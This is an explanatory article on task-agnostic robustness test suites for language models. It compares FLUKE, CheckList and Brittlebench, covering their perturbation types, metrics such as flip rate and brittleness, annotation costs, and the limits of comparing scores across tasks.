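# Task-agnostic robustness evaluation: what one test suite can and cannot show across different tasks

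## What is a task-agnostic robustness suite?

A task-agnostic robustness suite is a predefined set of controlled changes to test inputs that an evaluator can apply to any language task to see whether a model still answers correctly. Typical changes are typos, rewordings, a shift into dialect or an added "not". Evaluators normally test language models on benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers, and each question usually appears in only one wording. With a robustness suite, they also ask the same questions in other wordings, and sometimes deliberately ask slightly different ones.

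### One sentence in four versions

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of tests that range from spelling to dialect. For example, a spelling test changes "everyone loves dogs" to "evryone loves dogs", a syntax test changes it to "dogs are loved by everyone", and a negation test changes it to "no one loves dogs".

Suppose the task is sentiment analysis, where the model labels a text positive or negative. The original sentence is positive. Dropping a letter or using the passive voice doesn't change the opinion, so a correct model should label both of those versions positive. For "no one loves dogs", the label should change to negative. Keeping the positive label for that sentence is as much a failure as changing it because of a missing letter.

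Each of these rewrites is a perturbation, a controlled change to a test input. An item's gold answer is the answer counted as correct, also called its label in classification. A perturbation that leaves the gold answer the same gives an invariance test, while one that changes it gives an answer-changing test, in which the model's answer should change too.

Tasks come in two broad kinds. In a classification task, the output comes from a fixed set of labels. In a generation task, the output is free text, code or a worked solution. Named entity recognition, where the model marks the names of people, places and so on in a text, counts as classification here because Otmakhova and colleagues group it that way.

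Gold answers are harder to define for text generation. Otmakhova and colleagues check only the final number in school maths problems, so each problem has one right answer however the model lays out its working, but a summary has no such number to check. In their natural language processing (NLP) survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) call robustness "less well defined" for text generation, partly because there are no reliable measures of the quality of open-ended text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, leaves long-form generation out of its typo tests on the grounds that it is hard to specify uniformly how the gold answer should change.

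### What has to hold steady

Robustness, as used here, means that a model's performance on an item holds steady under perturbation. A robust model can still perform badly. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with results from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, got 13% of the questions right in their original wording and 13% on average in altered wordings. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 37% to 33%, so it was less robust than the Google model but much better at the task.

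Researchers disagree, mostly without saying so, about what exactly should hold steady:

- Wang and colleagues use robust accuracy. If x′ is a perturbed input, y′ its gold answer and f(x′) the model's answer, robust accuracy is the share of perturbed items for which f(x′) = y′.
- Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, look at agreement between outputs. A model is robust on an item if it gives equivalent outputs under every variant, right or wrong. Their variants also include changes of temperature, a setting that controls randomness in the output, so they go a little beyond changes to the input.
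- Otmakhova and colleagues compare correctness before and after, item by item, and count a change in either direction as a lack of robustness.
- *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses the worst case, so a model gets credit for an item only to the extent that it copes with the hardest of the variants.

An example from Ackerman and colleagues shows how much these can differ. They gave Llama 2 Chat (13 billion parameters) a passage on calculus and asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The correct answer is no. The model answered yes to the original question and to two paraphrases, but no when the question was in all capitals. When only the first letter was capitalized, it answered yes if the question ended with a question mark and no if it didn't.

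The model scores zero on the original and two in five on robust accuracy over the five variants, so perturbation appears to have improved it. But it fails the item on output consistency, scores zero on the worst case, and flips on two of the five variants in the before-and-after count. Otmakhova and colleagues defend counting a lucky improvement as a failure, because the model still depends on how the text happens to be written. That seems right for a test of stability, but someone who only wants to know how often users will get wrong answers might reasonably prefer robust accuracy.

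### CheckList's three test types

Much of the vocabulary for such tests comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Its method, CheckList, borrows from software engineering the practice of testing a program only through its inputs and outputs, and has three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples, labelled with the correct answers, that tests one ability. To test negation in sentiment analysis, Ribeiro and colleagues generated sentences like "I didn't love the food" from a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing. Google's commercial sentiment service got 76.4% of these sentences wrong.

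In CheckList's invariance tests, the evaluator changes something that shouldn't matter and expects the same prediction. The Google service failed 20.8% of the time when the evaluator changed the place name in a tweet to an airline, for example from Cuba to Canada.

A directional expectation test is for changes that should push the output in a known direction. If someone adds "You are lame." to a tweet directed at an airline, the sentiment should not become more positive. With the Google service it did in 34.6% of cases, counting only rises of more than 0.1 in the score. The expected direction can also be a specific new label. Two questions about the population of England are duplicates, and once one of them asks about Turkey they are not. Directional tests of this kind are the answer-changing tests defined above. (All three failure rates come from a system as it stood in late 2019, and serve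 only to show what each type of test picks up.)

Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions with each other, so the evaluator can run them on unlabelled text. But they don't check whether either prediction is correct, so a model that wrongly labels both "everyone loves dogs" and "evryone loves dogs" as negative passes the invariance test.

Minimum functionality tests fit poorly in a task-agnostic suite because an evaluator usually writes them from scratch with a particular task in mind. A template full of positive verbs, for example, is of little use for testing a maths solver. Perturbations can be reused across tasks, which is why suites like FLUKE consist of invariance and answer-changing tests.

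### Three meanings of "task-agnostic"

Ribeiro and colleagues call CheckList task-agnostic. Otmakhova and colleagues reply that it isn't fully so, since developers still have to design their own tests for each task. Part of the trouble is that the word can stand for three separate claims:

1. The evaluator applies the same changes to every task.
2. The same behaviour is correct in every task after a given change.
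3. The resulting score is comparable across tasks.

A suite of this kind can, at most, apply roughly the same changes to every task. Otmakhova and colleagues ran 17 tests on each classification task but 13 on each generation task, because for generation they kept only the tests whose automatic rewrites had proved reliable. They use "task-agnostic" to mean that one set of instructions for making the changes serves every task, and they say that not every test is meaningful for every task. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) divide the changes in *TextFlint*, a toolkit for the same purpose, into 20 universal ones and 60 task-specific ones, and warn that the task-specific ones may be invalid for other tasks.

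Applying the same changes does not mean that the same behaviour is correct. The dog sentences are enough to show it. These are the gold answers under three tasks:

| Version | Sentiment | Named entities | Is every word spelt correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone loves dogs | positive | none | yes |
| evryone loves dogs | positive | none | no |
| dogs are loved by everyone | positive | none | yes |
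| no one loves dogs | negative | none | yes |

Negation should change the answer in the sentiment column but not in the other two. Even a typo, which looks like the most harmless change, reverses the correct answer for a spelling checker. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that they could reuse typo tests across their tasks unchanged, but that tests that swapped names needed different expected results. Swapping a name should not change the sentiment. For a pair of duplicate questions, the expected answer depends on whether the name changes in both questions or only one.

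This also affects what "meaning-preserving" can mean. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a suite that perturbs widely used benchmarks in multiple choice, maths and coding, defines a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected gold answer the same and removes no information that the question needs. Under this definition, changing "everyone loves dogs" to "no one loves dogs" preserves meaning for entity recognition, because the entity labels stay the same, although a linguist would say the two sentences mean quite different things. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a change preserves the meaning of the text from whether it preserves the label.

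The same changes also do not give comparable scores on different tasks. Otmakhova and colleagues report that GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a flip rate under negation (the share of items whose correctness changes in either direction) of 23.0% on an instruction-following task and 10.5% on entity recognition. The two tasks define correctness differently, so these figures do not show that negation is about twice as damaging in instruction following. An instruction-following response counts as correct only if it satisfies every constraint in the prompt, so missing one constraint out of three turns a full success into a full failure. Entity recognition uses F1, which gives partial credit. If the model previously found both names in a sentence and now finds only one, its F1 drops from 1 to about 0.67, and the item adds a third of a flip. Some of the gap between the two flip rates may come from this difference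 in scoring, but we cannot tell how much from the percentages alone.

The problem affects more than one suite. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* openly uses "accuracy" as an umbrella term for exact matches in classification, word overlap in question answering, and ROUGE, another overlap measure, in summarization. Scores may not be comparable across tasks even for a change like a typo, where the expected behaviour is the same in nearly every task.

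### Everyday variation, attacks and domain shift

Robustness research also covers three sorts of trouble that a model can meet, and a result about one says rather little about the others.

Everyday variation means the differences in input that ordinary users produce without meaning harm. Ackerman and colleagues list odd capitalisation, extra spaces, missing punctuation, typos from hitting a neighbouring key, and paraphrase. The evaluator chooses such changes beforehand and tests every model on the same ones.

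In an adversarial attack, somebody searches for an input that makes the model fail. The toolkit of Gui and colleagues includes transformations, which change inputs without using the model under test, and attack recipes, which need the model's prediction scores to find a change that makes it fail. An attack can therefore produce different inputs for each model.

Perturbations chosen by search seem to do more damage than random ones. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random replacement of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) with HotFlip, a method that uses the model's own gradients to choose the replacements. At the same rate of replacement, HotFlip disrupted GPT-2 models more. The study used four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, which are small, old models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. There is little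 reason to expect the direction to reverse, because HotFlip selects replacements for the damage they are likely to do.

A security evaluation also has to consider the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which don't apply to typos. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses these, among other things, to classify attacks on machine learning systems. A model can handle misspellings well without having been tested against such attacks, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their own conclusions may not extend to strong attacks.

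Domain shift is a change in where the data come from, as when a model trained on film reviews has to judge posts about medicines. The new texts are usually a separate collection, not edited versions of the original sentences. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* leaves domain shift out of its robustness tests because testing it requires data labelled by domain and information about what the models were trained on. It also leaves out attacks because they take too many queries to each model.

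Wang and colleagues treat both attacks and domain shift as cases in which the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, whether someone created the difference or it arose naturally. They caution that little is known about whether robustness to one kind of difference carries over to the other. They cite work on image recognition in which robustness to synthetic changes gave little or no protection against natural ones.

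The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and papers label them inconsistently. Wang and colleagues treat dialect as natural shift, while Otmakhova and colleagues rewrite single sentences into Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and treat the result as a perturbation. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) classifies shifts between regions and platforms as "natural perturbations", and describes a benchmark whose character-level and word-level changes are called attacks. It is safer to ask how the inputs were made. If the changes were fixed before anyone consulted the model, the result concerns variation, whatever the paper calls it.

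Most of the evidence on task-agnostic suites concerns everyday variation in English. Negation is an exception to "everyday variation" because adding "not" changes the question, and the test is whether the model responds to the change. Otmakhova and colleagues limit their prompts, human checks and results to English, and recommend a new two-stage human check for anyone who adapts the suite to another language. Gui and colleagues cover Chinese as well. *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (2024) tests older models such as IndicBERTv2, MuRIL and XLM-R on Indic languages, and finds that the most robust model varied by task.

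## Why test every task with the same suite?

The same change can call for different answers in different tasks, and scores from different tasks may not be comparable. People still give four reasons for using one suite: it saves work, finds faults that developers wouldn't think to look for, lets different studies report numbers that mean the same thing, and suits models that have no single task. The evidence is better for some of these reasons than for others.

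### Cost

With a shared suite, nobody has to write new tests for each new task. Writing them doesn't take very long with CheckList. Ribeiro and colleagues report that users built a complete suite for sentiment analysis in a day, and a set of minimum functionality tests for duplicate questions in two hours. Someone with one product to test can probably spare a day, so the time saved matters more to someone with dozens of tasks.

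Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to do the rewriting, and needed only small edits to their shared instructions for each of their six tasks, such as naming the type of text. But people had to check the rewrites, and they have to do so again for every new task. For the four classification tasks, annotators hired through the crowdwork site Prolific judged whether each rewrite was correct and fluent, and then what its gold answer should be. With four annotators per item, this cost €7,233, a little over one euro for each of the roughly 6,800 items in the final tests. For the two generation tasks, the researchers skipped the fluency check and checked the gold answers themselves, which avoided annotator fees but took their own time.

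Checking takes less effort if the suite contains only changes that should not alter the gold answer. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 items for each combination of benchmark and type of change. Three experts also labelled 35 items per combination for the riskiest changes: typos, merged words, split words and the removal of common words like "the". The changes preserved all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. Running the tests also took little compute, about 300 GPU-hours for all the models they ran on their own machines.

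So a shared suite saves most of the work of inventing and coding tests, but much less of the work of making sure they suit the task. It saves the least on changes like negation, where someone has to work out a new answer for each item.

### Discovery

The discovery argument is that developers are bad at guessing which changes will make their model fail, so they should try a wide range. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) present a toolkit that combines several kinds of robustness test in *Robustness Gym*. They complain that tools like CheckList help people write tests but give little guidance on which ones to run next. With a fixed suite, developers don't have to choose, because running all of it takes little effort.

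The best evidence that developers overlook things comes from two user studies of CheckList. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment service, which had already gone through many rounds of bug reports and fixes. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, half of them minimum functionality tests, and implemented about 20 with the researchers' help. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, and said they had tested abilities they had never considered before. Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how many bugs the team found, and the study had no comparison group, so perhaps five hours of any organised testing would have been as effective.

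The other study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people, eight from industry and ten from academia, had two hours to test a version of BERT, an early Google language model, trained to spot duplicate questions. All of them had at least intermediate experience in NLP. Six worked unaided, six received a list of language abilities to consider, such as negation and the order of events, and six received the list plus CheckList's tools for generating examples from templates. Participants rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 5, where 3 meant a bug that deserved investigating and fixing. These are the averages per person:

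| | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list alone. The unaided group mainly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms, and didn't test the order of events at all. That omission mattered because, in the researchers' own tests, the same model failed 98% of simple pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?". The groups were small and the participants rated their own finds, although a new rater got nearly identical totals.

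This is good evidence that people overlook things, but it supports a fixed suite only indirectly. The participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, the type least suited to a task-agnostic suite, and they wrote them for their specific task. The help came from a general list of things to think about.

Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, report a less encouraging result for Weaver, a tool that uses a language model to suggest topics for testing. Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could detect a writer's stance on feminism and on climate change, using Weaver for only one of the two topics. With Weaver they named 57.6% more concepts that they thought should be tested, but they found about 11 failing cases in 25 minutes with or without it. Yang and colleagues expect that testers using Weaver would find more failures in longer sessions, when those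 without it run out of ideas, but they didn't run any longer sessions. In both conditions, a language model also suggested individual test cases. The unaided group in the CheckList study had no such help, which may be why the two results differ.

Otmakhova and colleagues take the discovery argument furthest. They want evaluators to test a new task without any "preconceived (and potentially wrong) notion" of which changes matter. They point out that capital letters hardly mattered in most of their tasks but mattered a good deal in entity recognition and instruction following. However, they never asked developers to predict these results. Someone who builds entity recognizers might well have thought of capital letters, though probably fewer people would have expected them to matter for instruction following. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues raise a different doubt, since the types of perturbation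 in their results behave like largely interchangeable noise. If that holds generally, a handful of changes would be enough and there is much less to discover.

### Is the criticism of CheckList fair?

The complaint that CheckList isn't fully task-agnostic follows from the discovery argument, since developers who design their own tests bring their blind spots with them. Otmakhova and colleagues add that CheckList's templates limit the variety of its examples.

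The complaint is fair about the work involved. CheckList's published tests for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension are three separate sets, and the participants in both user studies spent their time writing tests for one task. But Ribeiro and colleagues call their methodology task-agnostic, meaning the list of abilities and the three test types. They don't claim that one set of tests serves every task. Their software also includes ready-made text changes that can be reused for other tasks. The point about templates is only partly right, because many of the invariance tests for sentiment use edited versions of real tweets.

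FLUKE also relies on the developer. Someone has to check the gold answers for each new task, and Otmakhova and colleagues describe their tests as a foundation for developers to build more task-specific ones. But FLUKE leaves fewer decisions to the developer than CheckList does, which is an advantage for anyone worried about blind spots.

### Comparability

Suppose two groups each report how much accuracy a model loses to typos, but they make the typos differently. Ribeiro and colleagues swap a character with its neighbour, while Otmakhova and colleagues add a letter, leave one out or swap two. Both methods are sensible, but if the two groups get different numbers, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or only from the typos.

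Tran (2026) argues that researchers currently write their own versions of the perturbations they need for each study, and that small differences between versions make the results hard to compare. His open-source tool from IBM Research, *perturber*, is meant to solve this problem with a catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families, including word-level noise, odd characters, layout, padding and paraphrase. An evaluator supplies a text, the name of one perturbation and a seed (a number that fixes any random choices), and the tool returns the altered text. It runs no model and computes no score, so any testing program can use it as a separate layer. Brittlebench, by contrast, bundles its perturbations with the code that runs and scores the models. Even with a shared catalogue, evaluators have to say which kind of typo they used, because *perturber* has one entry for "typos" and another for "realistic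 typos", which covers errors such as keyboard slips and phonetic spellings.

Such details may affect conclusions. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases, in tests that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. They ran each condition only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance, especially between models with nearly equal scores. Still, two groups that each wrote their own perturbations could in good faith name different models as the best. Often, studies don't even share roughly similar perturbations to compare. Of the eleven earlier suites and studies that Romanou and colleagues list, four include word-level changes and two include paraphrasing.

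A standard catalogue of perturbations doesn't fully ensure that everyone runs the same test. In Tran's checks, rule-based perturbations produced identical text every time, given the same seed. When a language model rewrites the text, as in paraphrasing, identical output isn't guaranteed. For these perturbations, the only way to give everyone the same test is to share the rewritten texts, as Otmakhova and colleagues do.

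A standard definition also doesn't guarantee a valid test. Tran had a language model judge whether the changes kept the meaning. On average, it judged that the meaning was kept in 67% of the changes meant to preserve it and 15% of a control group of changes meant to alter the content. The first figure is low partly because the judge tended to count an added emotional opening as a different message. The check also used only six input texts, so it shows that the method works but provides little evidence about any single perturbation.

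Evaluators also need to use the same version of everything else. Tran cites Brittlebench for accuracy losses of up to 12%, but a later version of Brittlebench reports up to about 21%.

### Models with no single task

In 2020 developers usually knew what their model was for, because they had trained it for that purpose. The version of BERT in the user study only compared questions. Otmakhova and colleagues, by contrast, could give GPT-5 sentences to label, pronouns to resolve and maths problems to solve by changing only the prompt. The maker of such a model can't write a suite for each task, because users keep finding new ones. A set of changes that can be applied to any task is an attractive alternative.

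The suite's changes are general, but they have to be applied to existing questions, and those cover a fairly narrow range of tasks. Romanou and colleagues say their method works in principle on any text benchmark, but they report results from eight, six of which are multiple choice. People also use these models to draft letters and summarize meetings, and nothing in the eight benchmarks resembles that. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model, however, has a particular task and can write tests for it.

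### The objection that no finite test is general

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) took the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street monster, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The rooms are arbitrary (one is just for carrots), and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks of "general" ability are similarly arbitrary and incomplete, because any dataset, however large, is a finite collection that particular people put together for particular reasons. For GLUE, a well-known set of language understanding tasks, the organizers started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and format.

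A task-agnostic suite has a finite list of changes and a finite list of tasks. FLUKE's list of changes is less arbitrary than the collection in Grover's museum, because it covers the levels of language in turn. Its tasks are six existing datasets, and nothing about them makes them representative of language use in general.

Raji and colleagues also object to averaging across such collections. They quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who said that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that someone checking whether a mushroom is safe to eat would want 99% or more. Similarly for robustness, losing three points of accuracy to typos could be trivial in one task and dangerous in another.

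The best reply is to claim only that a suite can reveal faults in a model, not that it can certify the model has none. If a model gets a question wrong because of a missing letter, that is a fault, however much the suite leaves out. Raji and colleagues would probably accept this, since they recommend test suites such as CheckList among the alternatives to general benchmarks. They value these suites for showing where systems fail, not for ranking them.

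Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Ribeiro and colleagues found that commercial sentiment services correctly treated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but they noted that this shows only that the models are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

Small samples make the problem worse. GPT-5 had a flip rate of zero on about 100 maths problems reworded with old-fashioned vocabulary. If its true flip rate on such problems were 3%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of showing no flips in 100. So this result can't rule out flips on two or three problems in every hundred, let alone failures under other kinds of changes.

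The reply also depends on how people use the results. Raji and colleagues point to Microsoft's 2021 claim that a model that beat the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, marked "an important milestone toward general AI". A single robustness score on a leaderboard encourages similar claims, whatever its designers intended, while a list of specific failures is harder to misuse this way.

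Screening can also raise false alarms. Goel and colleagues spent three hours with a sentiment-analysis team at the software company Salesforce, testing the team's model on 172 slices (selected or altered subsets of the data). Performance dropped on 12 of them, by up to 18%. With so many slices tested, a few of those drops could easily be due to chance, and the team would need fresh examples to find out which. Other false alarms may occur when altering an example changes its correct answer and nobody notices.

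## How is one set of text changes turned into tests for many tasks?

To build a suite, an evaluator needs a list of changes, some existing test questions and a way to apply the changes. The hard part is making sure every altered question still makes sense and has a known right answer. Otherwise, the suite will raise false alarms. Otmakhova and colleagues had a language model write the changes for FLUKE and paid people to check them. Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench mostly with simple rules, which let them alter whole benchmarks at once.

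### FLUKE's 17 types of change

FLUKE's changes follow the levels of language, from single letters up to dialect. Three more types of change target known gaps in training data, such as the scarcity of names from some parts of the world.

| Level | Type of change | Example | Accepted by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthography | Spelling | fantastic → fantstic | – |
| | Capitalization | Battlefield 3 → battlefield 3 | – |
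| | Punctuation | little movie → littlemovie | – |
| Morphology | Derivation | killed → assassinated | 50% |
| | Compounds | new → brand-new | 61% |
| Syntax | Voice | Billy beat Tommy → Tommy was beaten by Billy | 76% |
| | Grammatical role | Bob sued Bill → Bill sued Bob | 59% |
| | Conjunction | hunting → hunting and poaching | 84% |
| Semantics | Concept | suspect → doubt | 75% |
| | Negation | were afraid → were not afraid | 73% |
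| Discourse | Discourse markers | when he stopped → after he stopped | 63% |
| | Appraisal | turns her down → coldly turns her down | 86% |
| Varieties | Casual style | a child suffer → a kid suffer | 93% |
| | Dialect (Singlish) | He would not say no → He dun wan say no | 86% |
| Bias | Temporal | treats her badly → treats her ill | 80% |
| | Geographical | Anna → Dongxin | 82% |
| | Length | did not defeat → did not manage to defeat | 72% |

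The last column shows the retain rate, the share of rewrites that annotators judged correct and fluent. Otmakhova and colleagues list no rate for the three orthographic types.

Most types of change have subtypes, some of which have little in common. Negation covers "not", "none", "seldom", "fearless" and "not unafraid". Concept changes include synonyms, broader or narrower words, idioms and invented words like "vibble", so a single "concept" score combines results for very different changes. Even synonym changes need care, because the suite's own example replaces "suspect" with "doubt", and "I suspect he is lying" and "I doubt he is lying" are close to opposites.

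### From prompt to rewrite

The researchers randomly sampled items from the test sets of six datasets. The four classification tasks are judging sentiment in film reviews, matching a pronoun to one of two candidates, deciding whether the last line of a dialogue contradicts the rest, and marking names in Wikipedia sentences. The two generation tasks are solving school maths problems and following IFEval prompts, which contain checkable constraints such as "write exactly 4 paragraphs".

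For each type of change, the researchers wrote one prompt for GPT-4o and then adapted it to each task. For compounds, they told GPT-4o to replace a word that has a single root with one that has several, and gave a couple of examples, such as changing "dull acting" to "lacklustre acting". For pronoun matching, they only had to add an instruction to leave the pronoun alone. In the item "Joe raced against Steven because he thought it would be easy", GPT-4o changed "easy" to "a no-brainer". "He" still means Joe, so the gold answer stays the same. But the sentence has also become more casual, so if a model now fails, we can't be sure that the compound caused the failure.

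The researchers applied most types of change only once per item to keep the rewrites minimal. This limits how much of the text changes, but not how much the meaning changes. Putting "Billy beat Tommy" into the passive alters more of the sentence than adding "not", but only adding "not" changes the meaning.

### What the annotators checked

The Prolific workers checked the rewrites for the classification tasks in two stages. In the first, they saw the instruction, the original and the rewrite, and judged whether the rewrite was correct and fluent. Only people in Singapore judged the Singlish rewrites. Each worker also got four control questions, in which the rewrite came from a different type of change. The researchers removed anyone who accepted more than one of these, and kept a rewrite if most of the remaining workers approved it.

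In the second stage, workers did the task itself on the surviving rewrites, for example by labelling each review positive or negative. The majority answer became the gold answer.

The workers often disagreed in the first stage. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, ranged from 0.14 for derivation to 0.53 for casual style. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that alpha doesn't suit their set-up well because it assumes a fixed group of annotators. They prefer a majority rate, which ranged from 78% to 91%.

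That is less impressive than it sounds. Their description of the majority rate is a little ambiguous, but the rate seems to be the average share of workers who sided with the majority on an item. If so, workers who answered by coin toss would score about 69% with four workers per item, and 75% with two or three. The rates for discourse markers (78%) and derivation (79%) are only slightly higher.

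Derivation seems to have been confusing for workers. The example in the table replaces a plain word with a derived one, while the published instructions for the sentiment task specify the reverse, such as replacing "tedious" with "dull". To judge that change, a worker has to notice that "tedious" has a suffix and "dull" doesn't.

### Why the generation tasks got 13 types

For the maths problems and IFEval, where no annotators checked fluency, the researchers dropped the types of change with a retain rate below 70%. This removed derivation (50%), grammatical role (59%), compounds (61%) and discourse markers (63%), which left 13 types.

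The cut-off selects changes that are easy to write, which may not be the ones most worth testing. For example, swapping grammatical roles was among the more disruptive changes in pronoun matching, with an average flip rate of 21.9% across models.

The ten remaining types with a known retain rate average about 81%. If GPT-4o did equally well on maths problems and IFEval prompts, roughly one rewrite in five would have failed the fluency check. The researchers reviewed the rewrites themselves to decide whether to keep the gold answer, change it or reject the item, which would have caught some of the bad ones. They rejected one problem about blue birds because GPT-4o had replaced a "blue" with the made-up word "sprat", which left it unclear whether sprat birds are blue and so how many birds to count.

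They also rejected a rewrite of an IFEval prompt that added a ban on punctuation to the original ban on capital letters. The rewrite was fluent and followed the instruction, but it made the task harder. Rejecting it seems right, since a model may fail the new prompt only because the task is harder. But this means the researchers' own judgment of difficulty helped shape the tests.

### The flip rate

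For each item, let *o* be 1 if the model answers the original correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *m* be the same for the modified version. Over N items, the flip rate is

U = (1/N) × Σ |m − o| × 100

Suppose a model gets the first eight of ten items right. After a spelling change, it gets item 8 wrong and item 9 right, and its other results stay the same. Accuracy is 80% both times, but |m − o| is 1 for two of the ten items, so U is 20%.

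This happens with real models too. In an earlier version of their paper, Otmakhova and colleagues used a score based on the net change in accuracy, and GPT-4o's score on dialogue contradiction after spelling changes was exactly zero. They later published a flip rate of 8.0% for the same model and test. If both versions used the same 100 items, four answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right.

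Llama 3.1's results show why the researchers count improvements as instability. The model got better at matching pronouns after changes in capitalization because the change sometimes capitalized the correct candidate, as in "The Humans were afraid of the robots because they were weak". Capitalizing "robots" instead might have led the model to choose the wrong one.

Each version of an item has its own gold answer, so the formula also works for answer-changing tests. In these tests, a model that always repeats its original answer gets the worst possible score. If adding "not" reverses the gold label of a film review and the model repeats its old label, it goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and both count as flips. In an invariance test, the same model gets a flip rate of zero, the best possible score. So a high flip rate for negation and a low one for typos could both come from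 a model whose answers rarely change after small edits.

Each test has only about 100 items, so the estimates are rough. For example, eight flips in 100 give a confidence interval of 4.1% to 15.0%. Some tests are even smaller, and the published percentages imply that the grammatical role test has only about 70 items in several tasks.

U also includes flips that would occur if the same model ran the original text again, known as the noise floor. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 ran at temperature 0, which should keep the noise floor small. The reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at their default temperature of 1, so more of their flips may be due to chance.

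### Brittlebench's rules

Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench as a layer on top of lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that many researchers already use to run benchmarks. The harness supplies the questions and the scoring, and Brittlebench alters the text before the model receives it. It has 15 changes in four families:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing common words, merged words, split words, and extra spaces either around punctuation or at random.
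- **Padding:** five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation:** an added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** new vocabulary, new syntax or a free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

All of these changes should leave the correct answer unchanged, so each benchmark's existing answer key still applies. The six multiple-choice benchmarks are MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The two generation benchmarks are GSM8K (school maths) and HumanEval (short programs). The published results for these two cover only Qwen-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

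The brittleness score works differently from the flip rate. Romanou and colleagues record whether the model is right (1) or wrong (0) on every item under every change. They then split the variance of these ones and zeros into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between items, which arises because some are harder than others. V_prompt is the variance within items, which arises when a model gets the same question right under one change and wrong under another. Brittleness is V_prompt divided by the total variance.

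In the ten-item example, with the original and the misspelt version as the two conditions, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The two unstable items have a variance of 0.25 each, which averages to 0.05 over the ten items, so brittleness is 0.05/0.16, or 31%. A better model that gets nine items right each time, again with one flip in each direction, still has a U of 20%, but its total variance is only 0.09, so its brittleness is 56%. A model can therefore get a high brittleness score partly because it makes few mistakes, and the score isn't the share of answers that change.

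### Scale, naturalness and human effort

FLUKE has roughly 9,400 altered items in all, and a side analysis of one model in the Brittlebench study covered 83,870 questions. Larger numbers give much more precise estimates. With 10,000 items instead of 100, the interval around a flip rate of 8% would run from about 7.5% to 8.5%. But testing a model on all 15 changes plus the original means running every benchmark 16 times, and Romanou and colleagues warn that the computation required could grow very quickly as people add changes and models.

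FLUKE needed far more human work than Brittlebench. Otmakhova and colleagues spent €7,233 on annotation, enough for about 600 hours at the €12 an hour they paid, and the first stage alone took more than 20,000 judgements. For Brittlebench, three experts each judged 840 altered questions, while GPT-5 judged 2,400 and found that five had lost something essential. Typical problems were a split in "greater than" or a missing "of" in a statement about quantities. GPT-5 was also one of the models under test, but it agreed with the experts 94% of the time.

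Brittlebench's success rate of 99.8% isn't comparable with FLUKE's retain rates. Romanou and colleagues checked only whether someone could still answer the question, while the Prolific workers also judged whether the text was good English. A question full of typos could easily pass the first check and fail the second. Even an answerable question can cause problems. In HumanEval, the models copied split words from the prompt into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs failed to run.

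Brittlebench's scale makes its changes less natural. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, so a 40-word question would have typos in about 20 words, while FLUKE's spelling change normally affects one. This difference may be part of the reason typos were among the most damaging changes in Brittlebench and nearly harmless in most of FLUKE's tasks. Brittlebench can also put five quotation marks at each end of a question, which seem more likely to come from faulty software than from a person typing.

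FLUKE's rewrites read more like things people might write, apart from the invented words and alternating capitals. But a language model writes them, which could make many of them easier for models to handle. Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's paraphrases did little harm to most models, and they suggest that the paraphrases may be easier to read because language models tend to standardize wording.

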